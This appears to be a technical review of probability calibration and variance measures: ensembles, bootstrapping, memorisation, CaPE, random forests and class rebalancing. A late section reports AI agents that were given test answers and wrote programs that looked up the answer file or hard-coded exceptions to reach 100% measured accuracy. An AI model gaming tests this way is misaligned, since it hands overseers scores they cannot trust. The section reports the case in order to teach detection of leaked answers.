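An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often with different seeds or bootstrap samples. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* warns that agreement among these models doesn't imply certainty, using the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Models trained to bet on the coin will all bet on heads, even though the result is almost a toss-up. The same caution applies to models that output probabilities. If 200 bootstrap models all predict 0.091, their agreement shows that the estimate is stable, but the event is still uncertain.

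Models can also make similar predictions because they share a mistake. Retraining the constant model gives about 0.01 every time, which is far too low for the high-risk cases. And when the random forests of Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues gave a patient a risk of exactly 0, every tree in the forest had predicted 0.

Bootstrapping can also understate the variance when events are rare. Suppose a model's prediction is the event rate among 1,000 similar training cases, each with a true event probability of 0.001. There is a 37% chance that none of them had the event. If none did, every bootstrap sample will also have no events in that group, so every refit will predict 0 and the measured variance will be 0. Across fresh training sets, the prediction would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, as large as the true probability.

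Reducing the variance is useful only if it doesn't add more error through bias than it removes. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained a neural network with a penalty for differing from the predictions of bootstrap models. On the GUSTO-I data, the average distance from the median bootstrap prediction fell from 0.059 to 0.019, with little change in AUC. An ensemble that averaged 200 bootstrap models was even more stable.

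This is weak evidence that the probabilities improved, because the penalty directly pushes predictions toward those of the bootstrap models and AUC doesn't depend on the scale of predictions. The comparison also looks odd because 87% of the ordinary network's predictions differed significantly from the bootstrap median, when only about 5% should have if the network were a typical member of the bootstrap group. Something other than random variation probably caused the difference, which would exaggerate the benefit of the penalty.

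The table sets out what each kind of variance can mean.

| Variance | If the model is calibrated | If it is not calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| High across cases | It separates high risks from low ones | Its predictions may be too extreme, like the memorising model's |
| Low across cases | Risks differ little, or it misses the differences, like the constant model | Its predictions may be too close together, or all wrong in the same way, like the zero model's |
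| High across retrainings | Group averages are right, but an individual's prediction depends partly on luck | It may be following chance patterns in its training data |
| Low across retrainings | Its predictions are repeatable, but may still miss differences in risk | It may repeat the same error every time |

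## Why the measures disagree between training and test data

The memorising model reproduces every outcome in its training data, so its scores depend heavily on whether people test it on those cases or on new ones. The table assumes that the model's 10,000 training cases have the same mix of risks as the new ones and include 100 events.

| Measure | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 98.2% |
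| F1 | 1 | 0.091 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.541 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.0182 |
| Log loss | 0 | infinite |
| ECE | 0 | 0.018 |
| Prediction entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Variance across cases | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| MAE against true probabilities | 0.0183 | 0.0182 |

The first six measures compare predictions with outcomes, and they are all perfect on the training data and poor on the test data. Entropy and variance depend only on the predictions. They stay the same because the model outputs 100 ones and 9,900 zeros on both data sets.

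The MAE against true probabilities barely changes either, but it is high on both data sets. The accurate model's MAE is 0, and even the zero model does better, at 0.0100. Only the MAE against true probabilities shows the fault on the training data. Comparing log loss with entropy doesn't show it, because both are 0 there.

### Why training scores are too good

On the training data, the accurate model has a Brier score of 0.0092 and a squared error of 0 against the true probabilities, while the memorising model has a Brier score of 0 and a squared error of 0.0092.

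A proper scoring rule favours the true probability only if the prediction doesn't depend on the outcome used to score it. For a training case, it does. Suppose someone draws the training outcomes many times and retrains the model each time. For one training case with true probability p,

expected (q − y)² = expected (q − p)² + p(1 − p) − 2 × covariance of q and y

The covariance across retrainings measures how strongly the case's own outcome affects its prediction. For a new case the covariance is zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier one for the expected Brier score. For the memorising model, q always equals y, so the covariance is p(1 − p) and the terms cancel to give an expected score of 0. A single outcome changes the constant model's prediction by only one part in 10,000, so its training score is almost unbiased.

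Most models fall in between. By a standard approximation, a logistic regression with k coefficients and n training cases has a log loss about k/n higher on new data than on its training data. With 10 coefficients and 10,000 cases, the gap is 0.001, which is small compared with the accurate model's advantage of 0.0184 over the constant one. With 200 coefficients, the gap would be 0.02, enough to cancel that advantage. The real gap would probably be larger, because the approximation assumes many events per coefficient and here there would be only one event for every two coefficients.

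### Early learning and later collapse

A neural network can predict good probabilities early in a training run and then memorise the outcomes later in the same run. Liu and colleagues observed this on their face images with invented disease risks. The predictions were well calibrated at first but later collapsed to 0 or 1, including on test images.

The likely reason is that the network first learns features that many faces share. Raising the prediction for one person who got the disease then also raises it for similar-looking people who did not, which keeps the prediction near the group's event frequency. Once the network can recognise individual photographs, it can raise one prediction without affecting the others, and the training loss keeps falling until every prediction matches its outcome. When Liu and colleagues drew new outcomes on every pass through the data, the network had no fixed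 set of outcomes to memorise, and the collapse did not happen.

They also proved that a much simpler model behaves this way. Their theorem concerns logistic regression with n training cases and d inputs, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the true probabilities really do follow a logistic formula. Training reduces log loss in small steps. If n and d are large, then:

- Over an initial stretch of training, the expected squared error against the true probabilities on new cases falls with every step.
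- If d/n is above a certain threshold and training continues forever, the model ends up predicting only 0 or 1 for practically every possible case.

With enough inputs, some flat boundary separates all the training events from all the non-events, even though chance decided many of the outcomes. Scaling up the model's coefficients then always lowers the training log loss, so they grow without limit and push every prediction toward 0 or 1.

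The proof relies on a result by Candès and Sur about when such a boundary exists, which implies that rare events make the problem worse. If the inputs are unrelated to the event and half of 10,000 cases are events, a boundary appears at about 5,000 inputs. If only 1% are events, one appears at about 520 inputs. Inputs that predict the event would lower both figures.

### Early stopping and CaPE

The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest log loss on separate validation data. This prevents the collapse but does not guarantee good calibration. In the linear scenario, the early-stopped network had an ECE of 0.123, compared with 0.041 for a network trained on new outcomes at every pass. Early stopping is also less dependable for rare events, because a validation set of 1,000 cases with a 1% base rate has only about ten events for comparing many similar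 versions.

Liu and colleagues developed a method called Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE), which starts from the early-stopped network and alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Reduce the log loss against the observed outcomes, as usual.
2. Sort the training cases into groups with similar predictions, and reduce the log loss against each group's event frequency instead of the individual outcomes.

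In the first kind of training, the model learns more differences between cases, while the second kind pulls its predictions back towards group frequencies. When the second kind starts matters, because it could not repair a model that had already memorised its training data. Such a model already matches the group frequencies on that data. Liu and colleagues found that using the second kind from the beginning was also counterproductive, since the frequencies are only useful once the network has learned something.

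The table shows squared error against the true probabilities, in hundredths.

| Scenario | Early stopping | CaPE | New outcomes on every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.21 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Sigmoid | 6.16 | 5.17 | 5.34 |
| Centred | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Skewed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Discrete | 2.24 | 1.81 | 1.52 |

CaPE helped in every scenario except the skewed one, where risks are lowest. The last column shows there was room for improvement in that scenario, so the problem seems to be that the outcomes contain too little information. On the dashcam videos, CaPE lowered the Brier score from 0.0859 to 0.0818, but Platt scaling, which only corrects the finished network's outputs, reached 0.0823. These results give little reason to prefer CaPE to the simpler method for low-probability events.

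### When accuracy improves and log loss gets worse

Measures on the test data can also disagree as training continues. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer network as it learned to sort photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. The version with the lowest test error was therefore not the one with the lowest test log loss.

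Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. Suppose that on test images it gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. If it misclassifies 29% of them, its log loss is 0.83. If those probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01 while the error rate falls to 27%, the log loss rises to 1.25, because the network is much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

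Guo and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as they raised weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so tuning it for accuracy tends to produce overconfident probabilities. They found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated too, but did not claim to have shown why.

That last pattern did not hold for all later designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer image models, such as vision transformers, tend to be better calibrated than the earlier convolutional networks. Reducing log loss can still make calibration worse, as happened in an experiment in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) that adjusted an image classifier's confidence. This is possible because log loss also improves when a model separates cases better, and that gain can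 outweigh a loss of calibration.

### Random forests that look perfect in training

A random forest can memorise its training data and still give reasonable probabilities for new cases. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, after a forest for diagnosing ovarian tumours scored almost perfectly on its training data but also did well on new patients.

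The explanation lies in how a forest averages its trees. Each tree learns from a random resample that contains about 63% of the cases. Take a high-risk case from the worked example, with p = 0.091, and suppose the trees are fully grown. The trees that had the case in their sample reproduce its outcome, and the other 37% rely on similar cases, which have events about 9% of the time. The forest's prediction is then roughly:

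- 0.67 for a training case in which the event happened
- 0.03 for a training case in which it did not
- 0.09 for a new case

Every training event gets a higher prediction than every non-event, so the training AUC is 1. But the trees have no outcome to reproduce for a new case, and its prediction is about right. Real forests follow this pattern less closely, because the prediction for a new case depends on the few training cases closest to it. Barreñada and colleagues describe "spikes of probability" around training events. Where many events lie close together, the spikes merge into a region where the risk really is higher, but a spike around an isolated event is mostly noise.

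They compared random forests with logistic regression on three medical data sets, using a version of AUC that handles more than two categories. Random guessing would score 0.20 on the tumour data, 0.33 on the head injury data and 0.25 on the stroke data.

| Prediction | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
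| Survival after head injury | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest was better than regression on new tumour patients, but worse on the other two test sets. In simulations with a base rate of 20%, the median training AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in most scenarios. The test AUC was typically 0.025 below the best possible value, and at worst 0.13 below.

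A forest's calibration on training data is no more informative. Across the scenarios, the training slopes had almost no correlation with the test slopes (−0.11). The median calibration slope on training data was always above 1, which would normally mean that predictions are too close together. The estimates above show why, since the event happened in every training case with a prediction of 0.67.

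Two studies of real events show how misleading training scores can be. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, where the base rate was 12%, a forest's AUC fell from 0.94 on the training data to 0.60 on out-of-bag predictions, which predict each case using only the trees not trained on it. *Storms prediction* (2008) had already reported a similar drop for storms. Out-of-bag predictions need no extra data, so there is little reason to report a forest's ordinary training scores.

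Good test accuracy does not guarantee good probabilities either. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) gives a simulated example in which a forest reaches the lowest possible error rate even though its probabilities are extremely poor. For probability estimation, Barreñada and colleagues' simulations support stopping the trees before they are fully grown, contrary to common advice.

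### Does a small error gap mean good calibration?

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, looked for a general rule connecting training and test calibration. They start from the fact that test ECE can't exceed training ECE plus the difference between the two. They then make two empirical claims about neural networks trained with log loss:

- Training ECE is usually close to 0, even when the network still makes many errors on its training data.
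- The difference between training and test ECE is no larger than the difference between training and test error.

Together, these would mean that a network with similar training and test error is well calibrated on new data. The evidence comes from six families of networks that distinguished artificial images of cars and trucks, and from similar tests with ten categories. In one run, training and test ECE were both below 0.05 early on, although test error was still above 20%. As the network began to fit its 10,000 training images perfectly, test ECE rose until it was close to the test error.

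If a model predicts only 0 or 1, its ECE equals its error rate, because the gap between prediction and event frequency in each group is then that group's error rate. For example, the memorising model has an ECE of 0.018 and an error rate of 1.8% on new data.

Even when the rule holds, it is of little use for rare events. An error gap of 1.8 percentage points allows an ECE almost twice the base rate of 1%. The rule can also fail. For example, a model might pick out 200 high-risk training cases, 80 of which had events, and give them a probability of 0.4. It gives the other 9,800 cases, with 20 events, a probability of 0.002. The model is calibrated on its training data. But if its choice of cases reflected chance, only about 18 of the 200 cases it picks in new data will have events. Its test ECE is then 0.012, larger than the base rate. Its error rate is still 1% on both data sets because no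 prediction reaches 0.5, so the error gap is 0 despite the poor calibration on new data.

Carrell and colleagues describe their claims as observations that do not always hold, and none of their categories was rare. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that a model's calibration error is similar on training and test data under a stricter condition, which is that a broad class of statistical tests gives nearly the same average result on both. The allowed difference between those results is again an absolute amount, so it would have to be well below the base rate for the proof to be useful for rare events.

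### Training on equal numbers of events and non-events

The measures can also disagree because someone changed the base rate in the training data. When events are rare, people often discard non-events or copy events until the two are equally common. Keeping a random fraction β of the non-events multiplies the odds of the event by 1/β, the same effect as the extra weight on events described earlier. At a base rate of 1%, making the two equally common means keeping one non-event in 99 or copying each event until it appears 99 times, and either change turns a true probability of 0.01 into 0.5.

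A model that learned the rebalanced probabilities perfectly would predict 0.090 for the low-risk cases of the worked example and 0.908 for the high-risk ones. On the original 10,000 cases, its predictions add up to 1,720 events instead of 100. Its AUC is still 0.909, because rebalancing keeps the cases in the same order. *AutoRegressive Planet Search* (2019) notes this about a forest trained to find planets around other stars. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's F1 rises from 0 to 0.165, which makes rebalancing look like an improvement.

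Comparing training and test log loss would not reveal the error in this example, because the model's log loss is about 0.305 on both the rebalanced data and the original data. Always predicting the base rate gives a log loss of 0.693 on the rebalanced data and 0.056 on the original data, so the model does much better than this baseline on the rebalanced data but much worse on the original data.

The correction reverses the change in the odds:

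corrected q = βq / (βq + 1 − q)

With β = 1/99, the formula turns 0.908 back into 0.091 and 0.090 into 0.001. If only the base rates are known, β is b(1 − b′) / (b′(1 − b)), where b is the real base rate and b′ is the share of events in the rebalanced data. The formula is exact only if the model's probabilities were right for the rebalanced data. Discarding non-events makes this less likely. With 100 events, it leaves only 200 training cases, so the predictions will vary more from one retraining to another.

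Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested rebalancing with logistic regression by discarding non-events, copying events, or creating artificial events similar to the real ones. All three methods produced models that strongly overestimated risk, and none improved AUC. Rebalancing improved the balance between missed events and false alarms at the default threshold, but moving the threshold had a similar effect without distorting the probabilities.

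Some methods have their own bias, which this formula does not remove. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) trained decision trees on simulated data with average event rates from 49.8% down to 0.2%. Except when the data were almost balanced, the trees' predictions were higher on average than the true probabilities, by as much as 23.4%.

*Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) traces the bias to the way a tree chooses its splits. It considers a tree that uses one input, spread evenly over a range, and keeps splitting until events and non-events are fully separated. With k events among n cases, the average predicted probability is expected to be

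k / (n + 1) + (expected number of events at the ends of the range) / (2(n + 1))

A tree places each split halfway between an event and the nearest non-event. The region around an event in the middle of the range therefore covers half the gap on either side, while the region around an event at the end covers half of one gap and all the space beyond the event. If the tree picked an input at random, the average prediction would be correct. But trees pick the input that separates the outcomes most easily, and an event at the end of a range takes only one split to isolate. With one event among 100 cases and many inputs to choose from, the average prediction would be 1.5/101, almost 50% too high.

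This contradicts the common view that learning methods underestimate rare events. *GEV-Canonical Regression for Accurate Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Agarwal, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2014) describes logistic regression as tending to underestimate them, and reports that a loss function designed for rare events did better than discarding or reweighting cases. However, an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept always predicts the correct total number of events on its own training data, so any underestimation would have to affect particular cases or appear only on new data. Since the direction of the error depends on the method, comparing predicted and observed totals on held-out data is safer than assuming that predicted probabilities of rare events are too low.

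### When a model can read the test answers

A test set can reveal memorisation only if the model has not learned from the test outcomes. To demonstrate this, Dai and colleagues asked AI agents running GPT-5.6 Luna to write programs, based on 50 training examples, that predict outcomes in ProbabilityBench's three simulated worlds. They also gave some agents the 500 test cases with their outcomes and told them to maximise accuracy on those cases.

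Dai and colleagues then scored the programs in two ways. Measured accuracy is the share of recorded outcomes that a program got right. Expected accuracy is the average true probability of the answers it gave, so it doesn't depend on which outcomes occurred. The table shows three of the programs.

| Program | Measured accuracy | Expected accuracy | Best attainable expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
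| Credit risk, with test answers | 100% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Covert transfer, with test answers | 100% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Covert transfer, without test answers | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The program without the answers used the correct rule, which is to check whether the secret letter is in the right place. The covert-transfer program with the answers used the same rule but added a list of 11 exceptions, cases in which the letter was there by accident. The true probability of a hidden letter in each of these cases was 0.96, so "no" was a bad prediction that happened to match the record. Each exception lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.93, so 11 exceptions in 500 cases account for the whole drop from 98.2% to 96.2%.

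The memorising model has the same weakness on its training data. Its measured accuracy there is 100%, but its expected accuracy is 98.2%, below the 99% from always answering "no".

Removing the answers after training does not always expose the cheating. The credit-risk program looked up each case in the answer file, and its accuracy fell to 83.8% when Dai and colleagues deleted the file. The covert-transfer program had the exceptions written into its code, so deleting the file had no effect. Testing both programs on new cases would have exposed the cheating.

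A score that is too good can be a warning sign. The credit-risk program gave probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01 to the cases it looked up, for a log loss of about 0.01. The true probabilities in that world have an average entropy of about 0.09, so no predictor without the answers can expect a lower log loss. With real data, nobody knows this limit. An impossibly high accuracy is also harder to notice when events are rare, because always answering "no" is then already close to 100% accurate.

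### Reading training and test values together

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect training scores, and a test log loss worse than the base rate's | The model memorised outcomes | Stop training earlier or use a simpler model |
| Test accuracy steady or rising while test log loss rises | The model is becoming overconfident | Choose the version by validation log loss, then recalibrate |
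| A forest's training AUC near 1, with a lower test AUC | Normal for fully grown trees | Ignore the training value and use out-of-bag predictions |
| Similar AUC on both, but far too many events predicted on test data | Someone rebalanced the training data, or the base rate changed | Correct the odds |
| Similar entropy or variance on both | Says little about accuracy | Compare entropy with test log loss |
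| Near-perfect scores on both | The event is easy to predict, answers leaked, or the test set has very few events | Test on new cases with enough events |

Chance alone can produce several of these patterns when the test set is small. If a model's probabilities are exactly right and add up to ten expected events, the actual number will still be 5 or fewer, or 15 or more, about one time in seven.
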